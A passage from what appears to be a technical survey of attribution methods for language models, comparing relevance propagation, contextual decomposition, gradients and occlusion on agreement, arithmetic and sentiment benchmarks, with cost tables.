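Since ε is tiny, the bracket is close to zero and almost no net relevance gets through. This happens because the sum of the gradient × input scores measures how the output responds when all the inputs are scaled together, and multiplying them all by 1.1, for example, leaves the normalised output unchanged.

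For example, normalising the list (3, 2, 1) gives (1.22, 0, −1.22). If the class score is the first of these numbers, gradient × input assigns the three inputs scores of 0.61, −0.82 and 0.20, which add up to zero apart from rounding. Each input still gets a score, but the scores no longer add up to the class score of 1.22.

### Stopping at the attention heads

An early way around these problems was to stop propagating relevance before it reached the input words. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, stopped at the attention heads because they wanted to know which heads matter in machine translation. They calculated each head's relevance by summing the relevances of its neurons and dividing by the total for its layer. They then averaged this share over all the words the model generated for a development set.

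Their rules came from the work of Ding and colleagues on recurrent translation networks. For sums, these amount to the basic rule. For a product, each factor receives a share in proportion to its value:

$$w_{u\to v} = \frac{u}{\sum_{u'} u'} \quad\text{if}\quad v = \prod_{u'} u'$$

Dividing relevance between two multiplied factors in proportion to their values conserves it, but the division is hard to justify. Factors of 0.25 and 4 receive about 6% and 94% of the relevance, while factors of 2.5 and 0.4, which have the same product, receive about 86% and 14%. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, add that the rules of Ding and colleagues can become numerically unstable at the softmax and do not conserve relevance in matrix multiplication.

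The ranking of heads was still informative. In each layer, a few heads had much more relevance than the rest. Many of them attended to the neighbouring word, and others followed a grammatical relation, such as that between a verb and its object. In the first layer, one head had far more relevance than the others. In a model trained on film subtitles, it pointed to the rarest word of the sentence in 66% of cases, excluding sentences made up entirely of very common words.

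Voita and colleagues also tested the importance of specialised heads by training the model further with a penalty on the number of active heads. On the subtitles, removing all but 4 of the 48 heads in the encoder (the part that reads the source sentence) lowered BLEU, a 100-point measure of translation quality, by 0.25 points. On a harder collection, 10 heads were enough to keep the drop within 0.15 points. Heads with clear grammatical or positional roles were removed last. This agrees with the LRP ranking, but the encoder kept learning during the pruning, so the remaining heads may have taken on functions of the removed ones.

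### Attention weights as constants

Ali and colleagues carried relevance all the way to the words. Their solution is to treat the attention weights as if they were fixed, like the weights of an ordinary linear layer. The basic rule then applies:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,p_{i'j}}\,R(y_j)$$

In the two-word example, this gives 1.6 and 0.2, which add up to 1.8. Layer normalisation is treated the same way. Holding the standard deviation constant leaves only the subtraction of the mean, which is linear. For the list (3, 2, 1), the relevances become 2.45, −0.82 and −0.41, which add up to the first normalised value, 1.22.

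The drawback is the same as for the LSTM gate rule, which also gives all the relevance to the signal. The query receives no relevance, and no word receives any for its effect on where the model attends. If *not* changes the prediction by increasing the model's attention to *funny*, the relevance goes to *funny* alone.

The explanation can omit the effect of word order in the same way. Llama models encode position by rotating the queries and keys, so position affects the output only through the attention weights. Holding those weights constant therefore assigns no relevance to position. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) calls positional attribution "the missing ingredient" for explaining transformers in its subtitle.

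### AttnLRP: sharing relevance between attention and content

Achtibat and colleagues object that treating attention as a constant avoids the nonlinear steps without explaining them. Their method, AttnLRP, approximates each operation by a first-order Taylor expansion. Input *i* of an operation $f_j$ receives

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}\,x_i\,\frac{R_j}{f_j(x)}$$

and a bias term absorbs whatever the inputs do not account for. For products, they give each factor half of the relevance. When a head multiplies its attention matrix *A* by the contents *V* to get the output *O*, an attention weight receives

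$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}\,V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\,R(O_{jp})$$

and the contents receive the other half. The relevance of the attention weights then has to pass through the softmax. The expansion gives each comparison score

$$R(q_i) = q_i\Big(R(p_i) - p_i\sum_k R(p_k)\Big)$$

In the two-word example, the contents now receive 0.8 and 0.1, and so do the attention weights. The first comparison score receives 1.39 × (0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.11, and the second receives nothing. The remaining 0.79 goes to the bias of the softmax. AttnLRP thus assigns some relevance to the query and key, but only 1.01 of the original 1.8 reaches the inputs of the head. Arras and colleagues defend this loss by arguing that a softmax, much like a layer with a bias, has a non-zero output even when all its inputs are zero.

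Another weakness of the half-and-half rule is that it can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function. For example, if a network computes *abc* by multiplying *a* and *b* first, *c* receives half of the relevance and *a* and *b* receive a quarter each. If it multiplies *b* and *c* first, *a* receives half.

Achtibat and colleagues found AttnLRP more faithful on Llama 2, Mixtral and Flan-T5 than the alternatives they tested, including the rules of Ali and colleagues. LRP scores can still differ from occlusion scores, and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines this difference.

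*LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) avoids writing rules for each operation by applying integrated gradients separately to the attention block and the MLP of each layer in BERT, a transformer that reads the whole text at once. Completeness then takes the place of conservation, but every block needs a baseline. The attention baseline strongly affected how well the attributions for the two parts agreed with an attribution for the whole layer, while the MLP baseline had little effect.

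### LRP as a modified gradient

Ali and colleagues noticed that they could implement all of these rules without a special backward pass, by marking certain quantities as constants in the forward pass and then running ordinary gradient × input. In the PyTorch library, the function `detach()` marks a quantity as constant by keeping its value but stopping derivatives from flowing through it.

Arras and colleagues proved that the approach works for a complete transformer and extended it to AttnLRP. Writing const(·) for a detached quantity, the replacements are:

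| Operation | Replacement in the forward pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, constant weights | $y_j = \sum_i x_i\,\mathrm{const}(p_{ij})$ | Contents receive all the relevance |
| Layer normalisation | $(x_i - \mathrm{mean}) / \mathrm{const}(\text{standard deviation})$ | Relevance passes as through a linear layer |
| Product in AttnLRP | $\tfrac12 ab + \mathrm{const}(\tfrac12 ab)$ | Each factor receives half |
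| Activation function *g* | $z \cdot \mathrm{const}(g(z)/z)$ | Relevance passes through unchanged |

In the third row, the output is still *ab*, but its derivative with respect to *a* is *b*/2, so multiplying by *a* gives *ab*/2. The softmax does not have to be replaced, because the AttnLRP rule for it already equals gradient × input. The code is shorter than a set of explicit rules and ran faster than the original AttnLRP software.

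Because the trick is simple, it is also easy to apply incompletely. According to Arras and colleagues, the early code of Ali and colleagues used LRP rules only in the attention blocks and let the ordinary gradient pass through the activation functions of the MLPs, so the published "LRP" results came from a mixture of two methods. The first implementation for a complete transformer that Arras and colleagues know of dates from 2023.

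### Finding the subject of a verb

Separate studies had found LRP variants and the decomposition method ALTI-Logit to be the best of the methods they tested, but none had compared the two. In 2025 Arras and colleagues compared them on a task in which a language model chooses between the singular and plural form of a verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet *are*". The choice should depend on the subject, *keys*, even though *cabinet* is closer to the verb, so each explanation can be checked against a known answer.

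About 29,000 examples came from natural text, and a parser found the subject of each verb. Only the examples in which the model chose the correct verb form were kept. The explanations were contrastive, meaning that they explained the difference between the scores of the two verb forms. This removes the effect of anything that made both forms likely, such as the fact that a verb comes next.

Besides LRP with constant attention weights and AttnLRP, they tested ALTI-Logit. This method splits the final score into contributions from each attention block and MLP, and traces the attention contributions back to the words. It does not trace the MLP contributions any further. "Gradient" in the table is the size of the gradient, using the better of two ways to measure it. The figures show how often the subject was among the two tokens with the highest scores, in per cent:

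| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 86.7 | 88.5 | 69.0 | 61.4 |
| LRP | 68.8 | 56.0 | 73.8 | 82.3 | 69.0 | 74.7 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 64.1 | 70.5 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| Gradient | 77.5 | 55.5 | 59.2 | 57.9 | 28.3 | 27.5 |
| Gradient × input | 29.2 | 21.2 | 26.2 | 32.1 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
| Random scores | 8.0 | 8.0 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

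Gradient × input does slightly worse than random scores on GPT-2 small and only slightly better on GPT-2 XL, which fits the analysis by Ali and colleagues. The plain gradient does as well as AttnLRP on the smaller BERT model but is close to chance on Llama. AttnLRP is clearly the best on Llama, but on GPT-2 it does worse than both ALTI-Logit and the simpler LRP. Because the ranking depends on the model family, a method's good result on one family is weak evidence that it will do well on another. Arras and colleagues could not explain this dependence, given that the models consist of similar parts.

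Even the better methods spread their scores widely. No method gave the subject more than 41% of the total positive relevance in any of the models tested. Some of the rest may be legitimate, because other words can help a model identify the subject, but the benchmark provides no way to separate this from noise. It is based on the assumption that a model that picks the right verb form did so because of the subject, which is likely but not certain.

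While making this comparison, Arras and colleagues also found a labelling error in earlier work. Ferrando and colleagues, who developed ALTI-Logit, had used a similar benchmark in 2023, but took the first subject in the sentence as the correct answer even when it belonged to a different verb. They reported a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.60 for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small. (This measure is 1 if the correct subject always has the highest score and 0.5 if it always comes second.) With the correct subjects, Arras and colleagues obtained 0.81, a change larger than many of the differences between methods.

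### One rule per operation

Every new type of layer has required new LRP rules, and the AttnLRP software needs a modified copy of each model it supports. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) defines rules for 47 elementary operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of for layers. Its system, DynamicLRP, applies them by following the record of operations that deep learning software keeps for computing gradients. The rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including Llama, Whisper (a speech recogniser) and Mamba, which is not a transformer.

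The main obstacle is that this record contains only the values needed to compute the gradient. The derivative of *a* + *b* is 1 with respect to both inputs, so the software does not store *a* and *b*, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, called a promise, and continues backwards until it finds stored values from which it can recompute the missing ones. It then divides the relevance and passes it down the path it has already searched.

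For addition, Lee and Millan Arias propose to divide relevance by absolute size:

$$R_a = R_c\,\frac{|a|}{|a| + |b|}, \qquad R_b = R_c\,\frac{|b|}{|a| + |b|}$$

A term that lowers the sum then counts as support, as in the example by Bach and colleagues. Every residual connection in a transformer is an addition, so the problem could recur many times between the output and the input.

Lee and Millan Arias tested the system on two models that answer questions by marking where the answer starts and ends in a passage. The highest-scoring token lay inside the model's chosen answer in 97.5% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 98.6% for Flan-T5-large. These figures are unsurprising, because such a model computes the score for a position from the vector at that position, and residual connections carry the word's own embedding directly there. It would be more useful to know which words of the question or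 the surrounding passage led the model to its answer.

### Attributing a prediction to heads and neurons

LRP assigns relevance to every neuron as it works back to the input, so it can also score the parts of the model. The standard way to measure a part's importance is activation patching, in which researchers replace the part's output with its output on a different text and observe how the prediction changes. This accounts for effects through later layers, but it needs a separate run of the model for every part.

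A cheaper estimate multiplies the change in the part's output, from *a* to *a′*, by a derivative:

$$f(a') - f(a) \approx (a' - a)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}$$

Jafari and colleagues introduced relevance patching in 2025. It keeps this formula but takes the derivative from LRP's modified backward pass. Arras and colleagues had suggested that decomposition methods might do better than gradients at this task, because these methods were usually more accurate at finding the subject of a verb.

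Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, need no second text. They start from the vector that the model uses to score the target word and send it backwards through the layers. At each point it becomes an "effective target", and the score of a word or component is the product of its vector with the effective target there. In an attention head, the backward step is a weighted mixture of three paths:

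$$g(t) = \mu_Q\,g_Q(t) + \mu_K\,g_K(t) + \mu_V\,g_V(t), \qquad \mu_Q + \mu_K + \mu_V = 1$$

The paths run through the queries, the keys and the values. Setting $\mu_V$ to 1 is equivalent to treating the attention weights as constants, so the point on which the LRP variants disagree becomes a choice of numbers here. For the softmax, Jantsch and colleagues use the AttnLRP rule and accept that the scores then no longer add up exactly.

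They tested word scores on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by replacing word embeddings with zeros. The result combines two measurements, the probability of the correct answer when only the top-scoring words remain, minus its probability when those words are gone. Both are averages over different numbers of words, in percentage points. The three tasks were completing factual statements, answering questions about a paragraph and judging film reviews:

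| Method | Facts | Questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient × input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Average attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Gradient size is nearly useless here, as it was for the Llama models in the agreement task. Integrated gradients does much better than either simple gradient method. The comparison leaves out AttnLRP, the method most similar to the new one, so it cannot show whether the new method is better. The experiments covered several other open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. All these methods need access to a model's internal values, so outsiders cannot apply them to models offered only through an interface.

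### Phrases and interactions in a transformer

CD also needs a rule for attention. The simplest is again to hold the attention weights constant and apply them to both parts of the split:

$$\beta_{y_j} = \sum_i p_{ij}\,\beta_i, \qquad \gamma_{y_j} = \sum_i p_{ij}\,\gamma_i$$

Layer normalisation can divide both parts by the same standard deviation, and the two parts still add up to the true output. However, the rule is additive, which removes much of what made CD useful. The β of "not funny" after an attention head is the sum of the values for *not* and *funny*, so interactions can appear only in the activation functions of the MLPs, even though attention is the step that combines the two words.

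Splitting the comparison scores as well would capture more of the phrase's effect. A score is the product of a query and a key, each split into two parts, so it expands into four terms, and only the product of the two β parts belongs to the phrase. But a softmax returns equal weights when all scores are zero, so a phrase that contributes nothing to the scores would still receive credit for attention. The sigmoid gates of an LSTM cause the same problem under the newer CD rule.

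Contextual decomposition for transformers (CD-T), which Hsu and colleagues published in 2024, applies the split to internal parts of the model as well as to words. Its main use is to find the small set of attention heads responsible for a behaviour, which is closer to patching than to ACD's phrase hierarchies.

Hierarchies of adjacent phrases are a poor fit for long prompts in any case, because an instruction at the beginning may change the meaning of a sentence hundreds of words later. A prompt of 1,000 words contains 499,500 pairs of words, and testing every larger group is impossible. SPEX, which Kang and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies on the assumption that only a few interactions matter. It runs the model on many copies of the prompt with different words masked, and fits a formula with few terms to the outputs:

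$$f(m) \approx \sum_{T \in \mathcal{T}} F_T \prod_{i \in T} m_i$$

Here $m_i$ is +1 or −1 depending on whether word *i* is masked, and $\mathcal{T}$ is a small collection of word groups. A large coefficient $F_T$ for a group of two or more words indicates that the words interact, even if they are not adjacent. The method needs no rules for layers, but like occlusion it depends on the model's output for texts with masked words.

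### Explaining generated text

A classifier makes one prediction per text. A language model that writes an answer makes a new prediction for every token, using the prompt and everything it has written so far. Gradient saliency therefore produces a separate list of scores for each output token $y_t$:

$$s_{t,i} = \left\lVert \frac{\partial f_{y_t}}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert$$

where $f_{y_t}$ is the score of the chosen token and $e_i$ is the embedding of any earlier token, from the prompt or the answer. For a prompt of 200 tokens and an answer of 50, this comes to 11,225 scores.

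Differentiating the log-probability of the whole answer needs only one backward pass, but derivatives of opposite sign cancel, so a prompt word that makes one output token more likely and another less likely may appear irrelevant. Adding up the magnitudes of the separate gradients avoids the cancellation but needs a backward pass for every output token. Another option is to explain only the token that matters, preferably in contrast to an alternative, as in the agreement task.

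The scores can also understate the role of the prompt. Suppose a word in the prompt leads the model to begin its answer with "No", and the rest of the answer follows from "No". The scores for the later tokens will highlight "No" and not the prompt word that caused it, because derivatives do not pass through the choice of a token.

LRP makes the balance between prompt and answer easier to measure, because its scores are shares of a total. In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) computed how much of each translated word's relevance went to the source sentence and how much to the translation so far. They used the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0, so all shares were positive, and a Taylor expansion for the softmax and layer normalisation. They rejected the version with α = β = ½ because its heatmaps did not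 look reasonable, which is a test of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

In English-to-French translation, the source's share fell as the translation grew longer. When the researchers replaced the beginning of the translation with words from an unrelated sentence, the source's share dropped sharply at every later position, even when they inserted only one token. They connect this to hallucination, in which a model writes fluent text largely unrelated to its input. Models trained on more data relied more on the source.

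Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, measure this balance and then change it. They study models that answer questions about images or sound, and use AttnLRP to compare the relevance of the image or audio tokens with that of the text. Text received most of the relevance, and the imbalance tended to be greatest on questions the model answered wrongly.

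Their method is called LIME, like an older and unrelated explanation method. Before the model writes each token, LIME adjusts the keys and contents in its attention layers to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P}\log\frac{e^{\Phi_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\Phi_k/\tau}} \;+\; \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $\Phi_i$ is the relevance of token *i*, *P* is the set of image or audio tokens, and τ and λ are settings. The first term rewards relevance on the image. The second penalises changes to the model's next-token probabilities. LIME discards the adjustments after each token, and the model's own weights never change.

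LLaVA-1.5-7B's average accuracy on yes/no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph rose from 79.8% to 87.9%, compared with 87.0% for the best competing method. The proportion of its captions that mentioned a non-existent object fell from 52% to 42.7%. The captions also mentioned fewer of the objects that were present (72% instead of 75.2%), so part of the improvement may come from mentioning fewer objects overall. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the proportion of captions with false mentions fell from 25.6% to 21.2%, and the coverage of real objects rose slightly.

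These gains are evidence that AttnLRP's scores have some connection to what the model uses, since pushing the scores towards the image made the answers more accurate. They don't show that the scores for individual tokens are right. The first term in the formula is lowest when all image tokens have equal relevance, but Allouche and Keshet found that relevance became concentrated on the parts of the image that the question was about. They attribute this to the model responding more strongly to adjustments there. A cruder measure of reliance on the image might therefore have led to a similar improvement.

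## Accuracy and computational cost compared

Word scores are easiest to judge on a task that determines the correct scores. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) built such a task from simple arithmetic. They ran gradient × input, occlusion, LRP and contextual decomposition (CD) on the same networks, then compared the methods again on film reviews. The methods ranked differently on the two tests.

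### An arithmetic task with known scores

Each input was a sequence of columns with two slots. Two of the columns had a number in the top slot, and all the others had one in the bottom slot, for example:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.9 & 0 & 0 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.7 & 0 & 0.5 & 0.8 & 0 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

One set of LSTMs learned to add the two numbers in the top row and ignore the bottom row. Another set learned to subtract the later number from the earlier one. A correct explanation of the sum gives 0.9 to the second column, 0.6 to the fifth and 0 to the rest. For the subtraction, the fifth column should get −0.6 instead.

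For each task, Arras and colleagues trained 50 LSTMs with a single hidden unit and tested them on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14 columns. The mean squared error was below 0.0001, so the networks had learned the arithmetic.

On addition, gradient × input, occlusion, CD and LRP with the signal-take-all rule were nearly perfect. Their scores correlated above 99.9% with the two numbers, and over 99.6% of the relevance fell on the correct columns. The subtraction results were very different. In the table below, the second row is LRP with the signal-take-all rule, and the next three rows use other rules for dividing relevance between a gate and its signal.

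| Method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of relevance on the two columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 97.9% | −98.8% | 98.3% |
| LRP, all to the signal | 98.5% | −99.3% | 99.3% |
| LRP, equal halves | 7.7% | −28.9% | 42.3% |
| LRP, in proportion to value | 3.1% | −8.4% | 15.0% |
| LRP, in proportion to absolute value | 1.2% | −23.0% | 15.1% |
| Occlusion | 99.0% | −69.0% | 25.4% |
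| CD | −25.9% | −50.0% | 49.4% |
| Correct scores | 100% | −100% | 100% |

The proportional rules did no better than spreading relevance evenly over all the columns, which would put about 15% on the two correct columns. They had also failed on addition.

Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion failed because the networks were trained only on inputs with two numbers in the top row and became unreliable when one was missing. They attribute CD's failure to its method of splitting the activation functions, which is inaccurate when gates are saturated. Addition does not expose these weaknesses because a network can add the numbers without tracking their order, whereas subtraction requires the LSTM to use its gates to store which number came first.

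Gradient saliency is missing from the table because it performed poorly, as expected from its definition. The derivative of a sum with respect to each number is 1, whatever the number's size, so saliency cannot recover the values. It may even highlight columns with an empty top slot, because a number placed there would change the answer.

The researchers consider passing this test necessary for a trustworthy method, but not sufficient. The correct answer is linear in the inputs, which suits gradient × input, and real networks have far more than one hidden unit. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) reports that the signal-take-all rule did worse on the arithmetic tasks when the LSTM had more memory cells. This may be because larger networks also store the numbers' values in their gates, which receive no relevance under this rule.

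### The same methods on film reviews

For the second comparison, Arras and colleagues reused the bidirectional sentiment LSTM from the 2017 LRP experiment. They deleted up to three words from each of 1,849 sentences and measured the change in accuracy, again computing relevance scores for the true class. They rescaled the results so that random deletion scores 0 and deletion by occlusion scores 100. Occlusion scores each word by how much the probability of the true class falls without that word.

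| Method | Highest scores first, correctly classified sentences | Lowest scores first, misclassified sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 |
| LRP, all to the signal | 97 | 49 |
| LRP, in proportion to value | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, equal halves | −3 | 3 |
| CD | 92 | 36 |
| Occlusion, class score | 96 | 50 |
| Occlusion, probability | 100 | 100 |

The earlier LRP experiments did not include this comparison. On an LSTM, LRP identified influential words much better than gradient × input, although the two had tied on arithmetic. The differences among the methods that scored above 90 are too small to rank them, since the standard deviations in that column reach almost 16 points.

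CD did well on the review test after failing at subtraction, possibly because a network can classify many reviews by weighing up positive and negative words, which resembles addition more than subtraction. The result may therefore be weak evidence of how CD handles sentences in which word order matters.

Occlusion clearly leads in the last column, partly because it measures a class's probability rather than its score. A misclassified sentence becomes correct when the true class scores higher than all the others, and only the probability takes the other classes' scores into account.

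### Why deletion tests can mislead

The scale in that table uses occlusion as its upper reference point because occlusion works nearly the same way as the deletion test, by deleting words and observing the output. A high score on the test therefore shows that a method predicts the effects of deletion, which is only one meaning of importance.

The larger problem, which Bastings and Filippova raised about occlusion, is that a text with words missing may be unlike anything in the training data. This probably explains why, in the subtraction task, occlusion assigned three quarters of its relevance to irrelevant columns even though the network was almost perfect on normal inputs.

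Suppose a sentiment classifier predicts "negative" whenever a sentence has no verb. An explanation that ranks *is* as the most important word in every positive review would do very well on a deletion test, and could do better than one that highlights *superb*. Deleting *is* reverses the prediction, but the word expresses no opinion of the film, and no ordinary review would trigger the classifier's odd behaviour.

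How a word is removed can also matter. Arras and colleagues obtained similar results whether they deleted the word or set its embedding to zero. But Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, found that zeroing the embedding (occlusion) identified a verb's subject more often than deleting the word (omission) did, probably because a placeholder disturbs the sentence structure less.

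Deletion results can also conflict because researchers use different versions of a method. Ancona and colleagues ran a deletion test on another sentiment LSTM and found that occlusion did better than LRP. Poerner and colleagues point out that the LRP version in that test treated the gates differently from theirs. Arras and colleagues add that it passed relevance through products by the ordinary gradient, which breaks conservation. The result is therefore evidence against that version, not against LRP with the signal-take-all rule.

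### Planted evidence

Poerner and colleagues avoided deletion by building texts in which they knew roughly where the evidence was. They shuffled the sentences of a test collection, joined them ten at a time and had a network classify each hybrid document. If the network predicted "space", the word with the highest score for that class should come from a post about space. Each sentence remained grammatical, although the document as a whole made no sense.

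The researchers used newsgroup posts with twenty classes and Yelp reviews with two. A separate test used ordinary sentences from Wikipedia. A network predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural, and the explanation succeeded if it gave the subject the highest score. The table shows the percentage of successes for some of the networks and methods, and its verb results include only correct predictions. LIMSSE, the researchers' own method, runs the network on 3,000 short excerpts from the text and fits a linear model to the outputs.

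| Method | Newsgroups, convolutional | Newsgroups, LSTM | Yelp, LSTM | Verbs, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 79 | 25 | 67 | 63 |
| Gradient × input | 89 | 59 | 81 | 73 |
| Integrated gradients | 89 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
| Occlusion, one word | 82 | 60 | 74 | 86 |
| LRP | 89 | 79 | 91 | 86 |
| LIMSSE | 89 | 83 | 93 | 67 |
| Random word | 21 | 22 | 70 | 27 |

On the convolutional network, LRP and gradient × input have the same success rate, as expected from their mathematical equivalence. On the LSTM, LRP's success rate is 20 percentage points higher on newsgroups and 13 points higher on verbs. This result agrees with the film-review experiment but does not rely on deletion, so it is considerably stronger evidence for LRP's gate rule.

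Gradient size is barely better than choosing a random word on newsgroups with the LSTM, and slightly worse on Yelp. Random choice scores high on Yelp because there are only two classes, so many sentences in a hybrid document share the predicted label.

LIMSSE did best on the hybrid documents but did poorly on verbs. Its excerpts contain at most six words, so it cannot detect a connection between a verb and a more distant subject. A method that works well when the evidence is a few isolated words may fail when the evidence depends on the structure of a whole sentence.

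The planted evidence is only approximately correct. A positive review can contain a negative sentence, and *few* is a good reason to expect a plural verb even though it is not the subject. Poerner and colleagues therefore trust the comparisons more than the absolute percentages. The test also uses only the highest-scoring word, so two methods can get the same result even if one gives all the other words random scores.

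Human annotations might not be better. The surname *Kolstad* occurs 13 times in the newsgroup collection, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a network could easily learn to associate the name with that topic. An explanation that highlights the name may be faithful to the network even though the annotator did not mark the name as relevant.

### Larger language models

Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, separated plausibility from faithfulness. For plausibility, they checked whether an explanation gives its highest score to a noun that agrees in number with the predicted verb. If the model wrongly predicted a plural verb, a plural noun should score highest. They also replaced the model's final layer with one trained to predict only singular or plural, so that the explanation would not include reasons for choosing one verb over another.

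They compared gradient × input with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the embeddings and averages the gradients over many noisy copies. These are the success rates on sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated English. The quasi-recurrent network combines convolution with a recurrent step:

| Language model | Gradient × input | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
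|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 45.2% | 78.0% | 81.6% |
| Quasi-recurrent network | 46.3% | 57.5% | 69.7% |
| Transformer | 55.1% | 84.2% | 73.4% |

When a model predicts the right number, random scores pass this test 54.6% of the time, while gradient × input passes 48.4% of the time for the LSTM and 55.1% for the transformer. Gradient × input was thus no better than chance, although it had done fairly well on Poerner and colleagues' much smaller verb LSTM. Ding and Koehn warn against assuming that results on small models carry over to large ones.

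Two tests of faithfulness measured whether explanations remain similar. The first compared explanations of the original model with those of a smaller model trained to imitate it. The second replaced nouns while keeping the grammatical relations the same, as when "the nun bought the son a gift" becomes "the woman bought the boy a gift". The first test relies on the smaller model working the same way as the original, which is not guaranteed.

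The more accurate methods also required much more computation. Each explanation took 30 gradients for SmoothGrad and 100 for integrated gradients.

### Counting passes through the network

Gradient saliency, gradient × input and LRP each need one forward and one backward pass to explain one class score, however long the text is, while occlusion needs *n* + 1 forward passes. According to Singh and colleagues, a CD call takes about as much computation as a forward pass, and each call scores one word or phrase.

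| Method | Passes or calls for *n* words | 20 words | 500 words | Extra cost of a second class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, gradient × input, LRP | 1 forward + 1 backward | 2 | 2 | 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward + 50 backward | 100 | 100 | 50 backward passes |
| Occlusion | *n* + 1 forward | 21 | 501 | None |
| CD, single words | *n* calls | 20 | 500 | None |
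| ACD, with stored scores | *n* to *n*(*n* + 1)/2 calls | 20 to 210 | 500 to 125,250 | Only phrases not yet scored |

The ranking can reverse when all classes are explained (last column). A forward pass produces the scores of all classes, so occlusion explains every class at once, and a CD call similarly splits every class score. LRP needs a separate backward pass for each class. To explain all twenty class scores for a post of ten words, LRP needs 21 passes and occlusion needs 11.

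A pass over a longer text also takes more computation. Arras and colleagues count the steps in a recurrent network, which processes one word per step. For a text of $n$ words, saliency and LRP take about $2n$ steps, while occlusion and CD take about $n^2$. For 500 words, that is about 1,000 steps compared with 250,000. In a standard transformer, attention compares pairs of positions, so part of the computation in even one pass grows with the square of the text's length.

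Forward passes need less memory than backward passes. A backward pass needs values from every layer of the forward pass, so the software must store or recompute them. Occlusion uses only forward passes, so it can discard each layer's values once the next layer has used them.

### The number of phrases in ACD

ACD starts by scoring each of the *n* words, so it cannot need fewer than *n* calls. The upper limit comes from counting runs of adjacent words. A text of *n* words has *n* runs of length one, *n* − 1 of length two and so on, down to the single run that contains the whole text:

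$$n + (n-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

This limit applies only if the program stores every score it computes. ACD can reach "great fun" by extending *great* to the right or *fun* to the left, and the published algorithm calls CD for both the candidate and the original group each time. If it extended every phrase in a 20-word sentence once in each possible direction, it could make 780 calls instead of 210.

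ACD usually stops well before it has scored every phrase, because it ends once it has selected all the words. Suppose each round only adds one word to a single phrase, until the phrase covers the text. Each extension creates at most two new candidates, so ACD makes at most $3n - 3$ calls, or 57 for 20 words and 1,497 for 500. Text with several separate groups of important words may need more.

Starting from larger units also reduces computation, which is why Singh and colleagues began with patches instead of single pixels on large photographs. If a 500-word text has 25 sentences and ACD treats each one as a unit, the limit drops from 125,250 calls to 325. The resulting hierarchy would show how sentences combine but nothing about the words inside them.

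Batching reduces waiting time but not the amount of arithmetic. A graphics processor can run as many versions of a text at once as its memory allows. With 32 versions per batch, the 501 passes for occlusion take 16 batches, and scoring all 125,250 phrases takes 3,915 batches. But ACD's next candidates depend on earlier scores, so it must either run in small batches or score many phrases it may never use.

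These limits do not hold if ACD can group non-adjacent words. A 20-word sentence has 1,048,575 non-empty sets of words, compared with 210 runs of adjacent words. Each additional word doubles the number of sets, so storing scores and batching cannot make an exhaustive search practical for ordinary texts.

### Measured time and memory

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports the average time taken to explain one IMDb film review with two language models. ReAGent and Value Zeroing use many replacements and forward passes.

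| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.31 s | 0.32 s |
| Saliency | 0.63 s | 0.81 s |
| Gradient × input | 0.63 s | 0.80 s |
| Integrated gradients | 6.45 s | 9.05 s |
| ReAGent | 17.50 s | 18.70 s |
| Value Zeroing | 45.20 s | 47.80 s |

Reading off attention weights needs only a forward pass, so the saliency time for Llama matches that of one forward pass plus a backward pass of similar duration. At these speeds, explaining 10,000 reviews with Llama would take under two hours using saliency and more than five days using Value Zeroing.

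Slower methods are not reliably more accurate. On a sufficiency test with IMDb reviews, where higher is better, integrated gradients scored 0.745, Value Zeroing 0.721, random attributions 0.707 and saliency 0.704. Value Zeroing took about seven times as long as integrated gradients but scored lower.

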